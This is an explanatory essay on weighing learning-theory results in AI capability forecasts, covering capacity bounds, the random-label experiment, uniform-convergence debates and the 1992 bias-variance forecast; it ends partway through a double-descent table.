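# How much weight AI forecasts should give to learning-theoretic superiority arguments

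## What a learning-theoretic superiority argument is and how a forecast could use one

Learning theory is the part of mathematics and computer science that studies how accurately a program can predict new cases after seeing a limited number of examples. Its theorems describe how fast error falls as data accumulate, how many examples a learner needs, and which functions a method can learn at all. A learning-theoretic superiority argument starts from such a theorem and concludes that one kind of learner will outperform another, or that some kind must fail. One such theorem, proved by Hayakawa and Suzuki (2019) in *On the minimax optimality and superiority of deep neural network learning*, is that deep neural networks, which are functions built from many layers of simple units with adjustable weights, can learn certain targets from fewer examples than a family of older methods can.

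People make strategic forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and when, to guide policy, investment or safety work. These forecasts sometimes rely on such arguments. If a theorem showed that the dominant kind of learner needs impossibly many examples for some task, a government might plan for slow progress on that task. The wisdom of that plan would depend on how closely the theorem's premises match the conditions under which engineers train real systems.

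### Supervised learning and the sources of error

In supervised learning, a program receives labeled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "not cat", and produces a rule for labeling new ones. The rule's training error is the share of the training examples it gets wrong. Its test error is the share it gets wrong on examples held back from training, which estimates its average error on everything the same source could produce. The generalization gap is the difference between error on new data and error on the training data. A program that memorized its photographs would have a training error of zero but could still be useless on new ones. When the output is a number instead of a label, theorists usually measure error as squared distance from the truth. "Loss" is the general name for whatever measure they choose.

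Most theorems in the field assume that the examples come independently from one fixed probability distribution, which the learner need not know. *VC Theory Overview* (Skalse, 2023) points out that the test examples must come from the same distribution, so that whatever is rare in training is also rare in use. This assumption fails for a chatbot whose users change their habits after its release, and for a robot whose actions determine what it sees next.

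*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the error of a trained network into three parts. Approximation error is the gap in performance between the best function the network could represent and the best predictor of any kind. Estimation error arises because the learner sees only a sample. Jiao and colleagues call it statistical error and measure it by the largest gap between true loss and training loss across all the functions the network could represent. Optimization error is the difference between the trained network's training loss and the lowest training loss that any setting of its weights would give.

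A short argument combines them. The trained network's true loss exceeds its training loss by at most one estimation error. Its training loss exceeds that of any rival function in the same class by at most the optimization error. The rival's training loss, in turn, exceeds the rival's true loss by at most one more estimation error. Taking the best function in the class as the rival gives

excess error ≤ approximation error + 2 × estimation error + optimization error,

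where the excess is measured against the best possible predictor.

A class with more capacity, meaning one that can fit a richer set of functions, has a lower approximation error but can have a higher estimation error. More data reduce the estimation error, but probably mean that a given optimization error takes more computation to reach, as *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) explains. Many superiority theorems control only the approximation and estimation errors. Hayakawa and Suzuki, for instance, assume "an ideal optimization", and two of the three approaches that Jiao and colleagues review set the optimization error to zero. Ordinary training, however, adjusts the weights in small steps meant to reduce the error, and may not end at the best setting.

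### Four kinds of result

An upper bound guarantees that the error is at most some amount. The classical one uses the VC dimension, a measure of capacity equal to the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of rules can label in every possible way. If the class has VC dimension d and contains a perfect rule, some learner has an expected error of at most the order of d/n after n examples, whatever the distribution. A forecaster who accepts the premises may conclude that a certain amount of data is enough, but not that less would be too little. When n is smaller than d, the bound typically guarantees only that the error rate is at most 100%. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, and it is compatible with any level of performance, from useless to excellent.

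A lower bound is a limit that no learner can beat across all the problems it covers. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) gives the lower bound that matches d/n. For every learner there is some distribution, which may differ from learner to learner, on which its expected error is at least of that order. A forecaster may infer that no method can guarantee faster learning on every problem the class allows, but can infer nothing about the single problem at hand. Skalse applies the point to neural networks. The classical bounds hold for them because one can construct a labeling that a network could express but would need a huge amount of data to learn, yet such labelings may never come up in practice. Because the labeling in a worst-case bound can be as awkward as one likes, the bound also ignores inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some functions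 over others that fit the training data equally well.

The worst-case error rate can be much higher than the error rate on a fixed data source. Bousquet and colleagues give an argument for finite classes that shows this, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Suppose a class holds 1,000 rules, one of them is right, and every other rule errs at least 10% of the time. A given wrong rule labels n examples correctly with probability at most 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that any wrong rule fits all n examples is at most 1,000 × 0.9ⁿ. After 200 examples, that chance is less than one in a million. A class of this size can have a VC dimension of 9, which makes the worst-case error rate 9/200, or 4.5%, ignoring constants. The figures differ because the worst case allows the distribution to change as n grows, so that some wrong rule is always nearly right, whereas a real data source stays the same while the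 engineer collects more examples.

A separation is a proof that learner A beats learner B on some class of functions. *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) compares a two-layer network, which adapts its internal features to the data, with linear rules on features chosen in advance. The target functions output 1 when at least one of m conditions holds, and each condition requires particular values for some bits in its own block of m² bits. Barzilai proved that the network learns every such function under every input distribution, in time whose logarithm grows like m^(2/3), up to a squared logarithmic factor. The linear rules need at least 2^(cm) features, for some constant c. Earlier separations of this kind held only for particular input distributions.

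A forecaster can conclude from this result that learned features win by a growing margin on at least one family of tasks. Whether translation or software engineering belongs to a similar family is a separate question, as is how large a task must be before the advantage appears. With the unspecified constants set to 1, the network's guaranteed resource requirement falls below 2^m only when m is in the hundreds of millions, by which point both requirements have tens of millions of digits. This doesn't undermine a paper about growth rates, but it would be a serious problem for a forecast.

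Two further cautions apply to separations. First, some show only that a deep network can represent a function compactly and a shallow one cannot. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) argues that this need not explain the practical advantage of depth, because training may fail to find the compact solution. The proof bounds approximation error but not optimization error. Second, a theorem about rates establishes which learner is eventually better as data grows, but a forecast usually concerns a particular amount of data. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, stress that two methods' curves of error against sample size can cross. If one learner's error is 100/n and another's is 1/√n, the first is better only when n exceeds 10,000.

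An average-case prediction gives the typical error, while a bound gives only a limit on it. *Learning curves for Soft Margin Classifiers*, for example, uses methods from statistical physics to compute a classifier's behavior averaged over all the training sets that a task could yield. This requires a stronger premise than a classical worst-case bound, because the theorist has to describe the data, while the bound holds for any distribution. Since the predicted error can turn out too high or too low, this is the easiest of the four kinds of result to test.

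*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) argues that theory is moving toward predictions of this sort. One of its examples is the linearized network, a simplification that keeps only the network's first-order response to changes in its weights. Theorists can accurately predict its test error once they account for the structure of the input data. Ordinary networks also change their internal features during training, and the same calculations often overstate how much data these networks need to learn.

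### From error to capability

None of these results includes a date or a job. A scaling law is an empirical formula, usually a power law, for how a model's loss falls as its parameters, training data or computing power grow. Forecasting a capability means stating what level of performance AI systems will reach on a named task by a named date, or how likely they are to reach a given level by then.

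Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey of 421 people whose good foresight about benchmark scores did not extend to AI's effects in the world. For the end of 2025, the median respondent expected a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with automatically checkable answers, and the result was 40.7%. The same respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion.

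Getting from a theorem about error to a strategic forecast takes at least two steps. The first is to estimate an actual system's loss from the rate in the theorem. Scaling laws help with this, although Simon and colleagues report that no framework yet robustly predicts the laws' exponents in advance. The second is to infer from the loss what the system can do. Either step can fail even if the theorem is correct and all its premises hold.

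### Weighing a theorem in a forecast

The rule for combining a theorem with everything else a forecaster believes comes from elementary probability. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used it for catastrophic risks. Their starting point was that a calculation gives the probability of an event only on condition that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Write X for the event and A for the soundness of the argument. Then

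P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

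For superiority arguments, let p be the probability that the theorem's premises fit the real system well enough. Let q be the forecast when they do, and b the forecast that the same person would make without the theorem. The combined forecast is

pq + (1 − p)b.

If a theorem implies that a certain kind of learner will win, then q = 1. Suppose the forecaster is otherwise undecided, so b = 0.5, and the chance that the premises fit is p = 0.2. The forecast is then 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, which is only ten percentage points above b even though no one disputes the proof. The rule can also be written as b + p(q − b), so the theorem can never shift the forecast by more than p.

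A value as low as 0.2 is not especially harsh. Hayakawa and Suzuki's theorem requires a sparse class of target functions, independent examples, Gaussian noise and ideal optimization. If each of these four premises independently had a two-in-three chance of fitting, the probability that all four fit would be about 0.2. This calculation treats every premise as essential, which may be too strict. Ord and colleagues ask whether a model is adequate for the purpose, not whether it is exactly correct, and a theorem that assumes Gaussian noise may well describe a system with non-Gaussian noise.

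Ord and colleagues also distinguish errors in a calculation from errors in the theory or model behind it. A correct proof nearly eliminates the risk of calculation errors but doesn't reduce the risk that the theory or model is wrong. They show how serious that second kind of error can be with the example of Lord Kelvin, who used the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate left out heating by radioactive decay, which no one then knew about.

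The rule makes one approximation in its last term, which uses b, the forecast made without knowing the theorem, instead of the forecast conditional on the premises failing. The two forecasts differ whenever a premise's failure is itself informative. For example, finding that real data have far more structure than a pessimistic theorem assumes is a reason to be more hopeful than before about learning from them.

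The baseline b can also be checked against past forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had expected much too little, AI experts somewhat too little, and company leaders slightly too much. With p at 0.2, four-fifths of any error in b carries over into the combined forecast, so a forecaster with a poor baseline will improve the forecast more by correcting b than by finding another theorem.

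### Questions to put to a past argument

A theorem, once proved, is certain. What history can inform is p, through the record of how often arguments of a given type had premises that fitted the systems people went on to build. Ord and colleagues note that the historical record often allows no more than rough bounds on such a quantity. Four questions make a past case usable as evidence:

1. What did the argument predict, and how precisely? "Deep networks will do better" is compatible with almost any margin on almost any task. A stated error at a stated sample size is not.
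2. Under which premises did the conclusion follow? These include the ones that authors adopt for convenience, such as perfect optimization, as well as those about the data.
3. What did the test show? An experiment counts for most when it measures the quantity that the theorem concerns, on the kind of system that the forecast concerns. A successful prediction about a small network on synthetic data raises p for small networks on synthetic data.
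4. Did the prediction come before the fact? Hayakawa and Suzuki open by observing that deep learning had already shown its superiority to kernel methods, which predict by weighted similarity to training examples under a similarity measure fixed in advance, and they offer their theorem as an explanation of that success. It may well be the right explanation. But theorists who know the winner can search for premises under which it wins, so a theorem found in this way is much weaker evidence about p than one whose author committed to an answer while the outcome was still open.

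## Capacity bounds and the random-label experiment

A long-standing reason to distrust very large models is that their capacity far exceeds their data. The classical bounds on the generalization gap then guarantee nothing, and many statisticians took this as a sign that such models would do badly on new cases, an inference that deep networks have tested.

### The uniform-convergence bound

If someone fixes a rule before collecting the data, the rule's training error on n examples is an average over n independent trials, so it will probably be close to the true error. But a learner searches a whole class of rules for one with low training error, and may find one that fits the sample by luck. Uniform convergence requires training error and true error to be close for every rule in the class at once, so the guarantee covers whichever rule the learner picks.

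The number of examples this takes depends on d, the VC dimension of the class. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, use the standard condition n ≥ C(d + log(1/δ))/ε², where C is a universal constant. With that many examples, every gap in the class is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Solving for ε gives

gap ≤ √(C(d + log(1/δ))/n),

which is of order √(d/n). The faster d/n rate in the previous section needed a class that contains a perfect rule.

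Rademacher complexity measures capacity on the actual inputs. Toss a fair coin to give each of n inputs a label σ of +1 or −1, then find the rule h in the class that agrees best with the tosses. Averaged over many rounds of tosses, the agreement is

R = E[max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ)].

A class with a single rule scores 0, and a class that can match every pattern of tosses scores 1. For tasks with two labels, the gap is at most R plus a small term that depends on δ and shrinks as n grows.

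CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images. Researchers have trained a small version of the image classifier Inception on it, with 1,649,402 weights. Capacity grows with the number of weights, so we can set d to that number and C to 1, which probably makes the bound tighter than it should be. Then √(1,649,402/50,000) is about 5.7, so the bound guarantees that the error rate on new images exceeds the training error by at most 570 percentage points. This is vacuous, because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Bringing the bound down to 10 points would take about 165 million images, roughly 3,300 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

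### Training on random labels

A bound based on the number of weights might overstate what a network can do in practice. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by training networks on CIFAR-10 and then on a copy with every label replaced by a random one. Nothing in the images predicts the random labels, so the error on new images has to be about 90%, the rate for guessing among ten classes.

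The researchers used two kinds of network. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters across the whole image. Multilayer perceptrons connect every unit to every unit in the next layer and have no built-in knowledge of images. The researchers also switched regularizers on and off. Regularizers are meant to limit a model's complexity, and include weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and random cropping of the training images. The table gives error rates in percent. Batch normalization, which appears in the table, rescales the signals inside a network.

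| Network | Weights | Regularizers | Test error with them | Test error without | Training error on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | cropping, weight decay | 10.95 | 14.25 | 0.00 |
| Small Inception, no batch normalization | 1,649,402 | weight decay | 17.00 | 18.00 | 0.00 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | cropping, weight decay | 18.78 | 23.93 | 0.18 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | weight decay | 46.65 | 47.61 | 0.00 |
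| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | weight decay | 49.61 | 49.49 | 0.66 |

Without regularizers, all five networks also had zero training error on the true labels. On the random labels, they fitted the training set almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. Training took longer by only a small constant factor, and the researchers did not retune any settings. When the researchers randomized only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily toward 90% as the share of random labels grew.

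The networks also fitted the training data just as well when the researchers shuffled the pixels of each image separately or replaced the images with Gaussian noise. They began to fit these inputs sooner than they had begun to fit random labels on real photographs, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than two photographs of cats do.

The same pattern appeared on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. A larger network, Inception V3, reached a training error of 4.8% on random labels. With the true labels, its test error was 22.2% when it was trained with data augmentation (altered copies of the training images), weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training). Its test error was 27.1% with augmentation alone and 40.2% with no regularizer, compared with 99.9% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit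 regularization helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small gap between training and test error.

In the experiments, AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit the random labels of CIFAR-10, so in that configuration a regularizer did limit what the network could memorize. The perceptrons misclassified about half of the new images, although Zhang and colleagues write that all the models "still generalize very well". The perceptron with one hidden layer had the fewest weights of any network and the largest gap between training and test accuracy. Counting weights therefore failed to rank the networks by how well they generalized, in addition to giving a useless guarantee.

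Networks that fit random labels memorize them but also learn something about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports experiments in which networks trained first on random labels and then on fresh images. The first stage affected the second, sometimes helping and sometimes hurting it.

### A small network that fits anything

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network needs few weights to fit arbitrary labels. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any n outputs for any n distinct inputs of d numbers each (d is no longer the VC dimension here). Its units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

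The construction first projects every input onto a single line, using d weights chosen so that no two inputs land on the same spot. It then places n thresholds along the line, one just before each point. Each threshold has a unit that outputs zero below it and rises steadily above it. The construction sets the output weights of these units from left to right, so that each weight corrects the output at the next point without changing the outputs at the points already fitted. The n thresholds and n output weights make up the other 2n weights.

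Suppose the points land at 1, 2 and 3, the desired outputs are 1, 0 and 1, and the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. At the first point only the first unit is active, with value 0.5, so its weight must be 2. At the second point that unit contributes 3, and the second unit, with value 0.5, must have a weight of −6 to cancel it. At the third point the first two units contribute 5 − 9 = −4, so the third unit must contribute 5. Its value is also 0.5, so its weight must be 10.

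Zhang and colleagues cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 28 by 28 pixels in three colors, or 2,352 numbers each. The theorem therefore implies that a network with 102,352 weights could memorize any labeling of all 50,000 images, and the small Inception has sixteen times as many weights. The theorem establishes only that suitable weights exist, but the experiment showed that ordinary training finds them in the kinds of networks people use.

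### Why the capacity bounds become trivial

The coin tosses in the definition of Rademacher complexity are nearly the same as the experiment's random labels. A class of networks that can match random labels on the whole training set has a Rademacher complexity close to 1, so the bound on the gap is about 100 percentage points. The VC bound is also uninformative, because a class that can produce every labeling of the 50,000 images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, which makes d/n at least 1.

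Better constants would not help, because both measures depend on the class of networks and the images but not on the labels, so they give the same bound for true labels as for random ones. The small Inception had a gap of 90 points on random labels, so a valid bound must also be at least 90 points for the true labels, where the actual gap was 14. Zhang and colleagues make a similar objection to uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change a learner's output, because it does not depend on the labels either.

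In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why the random-label experiment counts against the idea that training reaches only a small, low-capacity part of what the architecture can express. If that part had low capacity, the gap between training error and true error would be small on random labels too. True error on random labels must be about 90%, so training error would have to be high, but it was close to zero. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) write in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* that training performance could reveal "nothing at all" about test performance.

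*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) republishes the original paper with the same CIFAR-10 results and more careful claims. The original said the experiments rule out "all of VC-dimension, Rademacher complexity, and uniform stability" as explanations, while the new version says they rule out "several standard generalization bounds". The new version presents the random-label experiment as a test for any proposed measure of generalization. A measure that comes out the same on true and random labels cannot be a good one. The conclusion no longer says that no one has yet found a precise measure by which these models are simple. A new survey of later work mentions tighter bounds, the implicit preferences of training algorithms, and double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as models grow.

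### Counting only the networks that training finds

The experiment does not rule out one version of uniform convergence. Training on real photographs may produce a much narrower set of networks than training on random labels does, and a bound could cover only that narrower set. Many theorists pursued such bounds after 2016, usually by replacing the number of weights with a measure of the weights' size.

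Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, first checked how such bounds change as the amount of training data grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. Test error fell with the number of examples m as m^(−0.43), but the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. At those rates, sixteen times as much data would cut the error by about 70% and make the bounds more than six times as large. The bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of examples.

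They then proved that in some settings no refinement can make the approach work. In their simplest example, each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine its class, and very many coordinates of random noise. One step of gradient descent from zero produces a linear classifier whose weights contain the signal plus the noise from every training example. With their constants, the signal pushes the output 4 units toward the correct label. On a training example, the matching noise in the weights adds about 32 more. The noise in a new example doesn't match any noise in the weights and adds almost nothing, so the output stays near 4 and the classifier is right. But reversing the sign of the noise in every training example changes the output to 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets all of them wrong.

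The reversed dataset is as probable as the original. A uniform-convergence bound can exclude a small fraction of unlucky datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. If that fraction is at most a quarter, some dataset and its reversed version must both remain. The classifier trained on the first has an error of 100% on the reversed version and close to zero on new data, so the bound on the gap between the two must be close to 100 percentage points, even though every classifier in question generalizes almost perfectly.

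Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behavior in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of the moved points, although its error on fresh points was low. They conjecture that large networks in general learn boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities near the training data.

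This does not contradict the classical theorems. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for a problem to be learnable in general and still fail to explain one algorithm on one distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter also limit their claim to two-sided bounds, which restrict the gap in both directions, and to training without explicit regularization.

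Negrea and colleagues replied by applying the bound to a different predictor. They accept that the learned predictor may belong to no class with a tight uniform bound, and they prove this for linear regression with more variables than examples. They therefore pair it with a surrogate, the predictor that the same method would have produced from noiseless labels. Uniform convergence controls the surrogate's generalization gap, and separate arguments control the difference between the two predictors.

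*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) offers another reply, which keeps the learned predictor but compares only predictors with zero training error on the dataset in question. The reversed dataset is then no longer a problem, because the classifier gets every example in it wrong and is excluded. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to linear regression with Gaussian inputs in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*. They showed that if a predictor fits the data exactly and its weight vector has length at most B, its expected loss is at most about B² times the average squared length of an input, divided by n. Under suitable conditions, this bound converges to the noise level, which is the lowest achievable expected loss.

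This result is a success for uniform convergence as a method of proof, because it explains how a model can fit noise and still predict well. But the proof assumes Gaussian inputs and a linear model. Neither side of this exchange offers a useful number for image classifiers like those Zhang and colleagues trained.

### Wilson's reply to "rethinking generalization"

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) accepts that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail here, but denies that the failure calls for a new theory or has much to do with neural networks. The central idea is a soft inductive bias, which means a learner can allow all complicated functions but prefer simple ones when they fit equally well.

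Wilson's running example is a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power, trained with a penalty that increases with the power. If the data lie on a line, many settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly, but the penalty favors the straight line. If the data are pure noise, the polynomial uses its high powers to fit the noise. Its Rademacher complexity is therefore large, yet it predicts well when the data have structure. Wilson also reproduced the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, a classical method that puts a probability distribution over functions. It fitted every label, and its accuracy on new images declined steadily as the share of random labels grew.

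Wilson's formal argument rests on an old bound that charges for the function chosen instead of the whole class. Before seeing the data, give every function h a prior weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ))/(2n)).

If P(h) halves with every bit needed to describe h, functions with short descriptions get tight guarantees. This bound passes the test that Zhang and colleagues proposed. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, and a network that reproduces them will almost always need at least that many bits to describe. The square root then comes to about 1.07, so the guarantee is vacuous, which is the correct result for random labels. A network that has learned real regularities may have a much shorter description, and researchers have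 computed bounds of this kind well below 100% for real networks.

Wilson's argument shows that fitting noise while generalizing is not peculiar to deep networks. Zhang and colleagues had evidence of this themselves. A kernel method that fitted the MNIST training labels exactly had a test error of 1.2%, and adding regularization did not improve it. Wilson also shows that "no known measure can distinguish the two cases" would be too strong a conclusion. He treats the 2021 paper as a restatement of the 2016 position, although Zhang and colleagues had by then removed the sentence closest to that claim.

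The reply is weaker on why networks trained on photographs learn functions that are both simple and accurate. Wilson built the polynomial's preference for low powers by hand, but nobody designed the corresponding preference in a network. Wilson suggests simple solutions occupy far more of the space of possible weights than bad ones do, and cites an experiment in which researchers got competitive results by drawing weights at random until the network fitted the data. But Wilson also says the field is only beginning to understand how scale shapes this preference.

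Sterkenburg and colleagues add that the bound holds for any prior but is tight only if the functions that fit the data are simple under the chosen prior. The theorem does not guarantee this, because it depends on the data. Simplicity also depends on the encoding, since a function that is short in one may be long in another. Even a plausible measure of complexity can mislead. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed the MNIST images before applying their kernel method, the norm of the solution, a common measure of its complexity, rose from about 220 to 390, while the test error halved.

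The differences between architectures also remain unexplained. Zhang and colleagues fitted the CIFAR-10 training labels with both a kernel method on raw pixels and a small Inception network without regularizers. The kernel method had a test error of 46%, and the network had 14%. Wilson attributes much of the advantage of neural networks to their learning a measure of similarity suited to the task, and agrees that it is unclear why they do this so efficiently.

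### What a forecaster should have inferred

Like other worst-case results, the classical theorem shows that low capacity is necessary for a guarantee under every distribution, but not that it is necessary for good performance on a particular one. Sterkenburg and colleagues say that the expectation that high-capacity models would fail was a statistical intuition, not part of the theory. But textbooks taught this intuition, and one that Wilson quotes warns that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

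A vacuous bound is compatible with every outcome, so the forecast that relies on it (q) is the same as the forecast made without it (b). The combined forecast pq + (1 − p)b therefore equals b for any p. Learning that the VC bounds of large networks exceeded 100% gave forecasters no reason to become more or less optimistic about those networks.

Anyone who read the bounds as predicting failure would have been badly wrong about image recognition. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, had tens of millions of weights but was trained on only about 1.28 million images. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses 16.4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues measured a rate of 6.1% for Inception V3, which also had many more weights than training images.

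Held-out data were a far better guide to a network's true error. The network's weights are fixed before testing, so no search through a class can bias the result, and the calculation does not depend on capacity. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a standard inequality puts the true error within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured error with 95% confidence, provided nobody has used those images to choose among networks. That figure applies to an existing network on data from the same source. Forecasting a larger network's error requires extrapolating from a series of such measurements, and the capacity bounds did not indicate how fast the errors would fall.

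## The 1992 forecast from bias and variance, and double descent

Statisticians had a second argument against large, flexible networks, and it led to an explicit forecast. In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) concluded that the feedforward networks of the day were "largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception and machine learning". In these networks, signals pass from the inputs through layers of hidden units to the outputs. They argued that faster hardware would not help because the problem was a shortage of training examples.

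### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose a learner has to predict a number y from an input x. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average of y over all cases with that x, which we can call g. A training set D leads the learner to a prediction f, and another training set of the same size would have led to a different f. Let m be the average of f over all the training sets that the source could have produced. Then

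f − g = (f − m) + (m − g).

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term, 2(f − m)(m − g). The cross term averages to zero over training sets, because m − g is the same for all of them and f − m averages to zero. Therefore

average of (f − g)² = (m − g)² + average of (f − m)².

The first term on the right is the squared bias, which measures how far off the learner's average prediction is. The second is the variance, which measures how much the prediction depends on the training sample. If g is 10 and three equally likely training sets give predictions of 11, 12 and 13, the squared bias is 4, the variance is 2/3, and the mean squared error is their sum, 14/3. Random variation in y adds a third term that no learner can remove.

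This equation is an identity, so it holds for every learner, but it doesn't imply that lowering one term must raise the other. Geman and colleagues made that further claim, writing that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". The claim is true of some methods, such as the k-nearest-neighbor rule, which predicts the average label of the k training examples closest to x. Increasing k lowers variance because averaging more labels cancels more of their noise, but it can raise bias because the added examples are more distant and their labels may be systematically different.

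### The experiments and the forecast

Geman and colleagues measured bias and variance by training the same learner on many different samples. Their main data were 1,200 handwritten digits from 12 people, stored as 16-by-16 grids of black and white pixels. The digits were easy to recognize, so the researchers flipped each pixel with 20% probability. They drew training sets of 200 digits from one half of the collection and measured errors on the other half.

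For nearest neighbors and a kernel method, the total error was U-shaped, as the tradeoff implies. For networks with one hidden layer of up to 24 units, bias fell with more units, but variance rose and then dipped in the largest networks. The lowest total error corresponded to misclassifying roughly 40% of the digits. A network with only four hidden units did best after about 100 training steps and then got worse, although its fit to the training data kept improving.

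In another experiment, on digits without the pixel noise, they changed how the nearest-neighbor rule measured distance. The usual measure counts the pixels on which two images differ. The new one measured how much one digit had to be bent or shifted to match the other, and this change reduced the error significantly. They took this as a sign that progress would come from designing the right representation.

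In "Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma", Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat asked whether a general-purpose learner could achieve both low bias and low variance on interesting problems with training sets of reasonable size. They answered "no rather than yes". Their test case was a machine that could read any unambiguous handwritten character, whatever its style, size, lighting or background, and they wrote that a large enough training set for it "exists only in theory". They reached the same conclusion about recognizing objects in real scenes. They thought designers would have to find the important properties for each problem and build them in. They also saw no reason to expect hidden units with adjustable weights to do significantly better than fixed devices such as Gaussian kernels.

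The 1992 forecast is better evidence about superiority arguments than most theorems in the field, because it covered specific tasks, included a reason and came twenty years before AlexNet.

### What failed and what can be defended

Networks did learn to recognize objects in photographs from labeled examples. ImageNet's training set is about 6,400 times as large as each of the 1992 training sets. Geman and colleagues were therefore right that hard perceptual tasks would take far more data than researchers then had, but wrong that such data would never be available in practice. The second claim was a guess about cameras, the internet and the price of labeling, none of which the bias-variance decomposition covers.

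The 1992 paper's emphasis on built-in structure has also held up in part. The paper cited a 1989 network that Yann Le Cun and colleagues built to read zip codes as a case where a constrained architecture beat a general one. That network and AlexNet were both convolutional. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, convolutional networks made far fewer errors on new images than perceptrons of similar size. Attention, the central operation in today's language models, is also a designed structure. It lets a network compute, for each position in a text, how much to draw on every other position.

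But this defends a much weaker claim than the one Geman and colleagues made. Convolution builds in the assumption that a pattern is worth detecting wherever it appears in an image. Attention builds in less, and engineers use it for text, images and sound. Neither contains any object categories or rules of grammar, whereas Geman and colleagues thought that categorization "must be largely built in". A forecaster who concluded from the paper that some built-in structure greatly reduces the data needed would have done well, but one who expected every hard task to need its own hand-designed representation would have failed to predict most of the progress since 2012.

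The argument also assumed that larger networks have higher variance, which its own data did not support. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, reexamined the 1992 graphs and found that variance falls over roughly the last two-thirds of the graph for handwritten digits. Geman and colleagues had mentioned this decrease but attributed it to incomplete training. Neal then measured bias and variance in modern networks on several image collections and found that both could fall as networks became wider.

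### Why test error can fall twice

Linear regression on 100 training examples shows how variance can rise and then fall. Each example has p inputs and a label that is a weighted sum of those inputs plus noise.

While p is below 100, the regression cannot match every label, so it finds the closest fit, and each added input gives it another way to fit noise. When p reaches 100, the interpolation threshold, exactly one set of weights matches all the labels. Those weights may have to be enormous to reproduce small amounts of noise, because some combinations of inputs barely vary in the sample. Beyond the threshold, infinitely many sets of weights match the labels, and the usual rule is to take the one with the smallest norm, meaning the shortest weight vector. More inputs allow the regression to spread the noise over more weights, so each can be smaller.

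If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and the noise has variance 1, then with n examples and p parameters, noise adds exactly p/(n − p − 1) to the expected squared error below the threshold and n/(p − n − 1) above it. Above the threshold, the shortest solution also misses, on average, a fraction 1 − n/p of the signal.

| Inputs (p), with n = 100 | 50 | 90 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
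|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error added by noise | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 100 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |
| Share of signal missed | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 9% | 50% | 90% |

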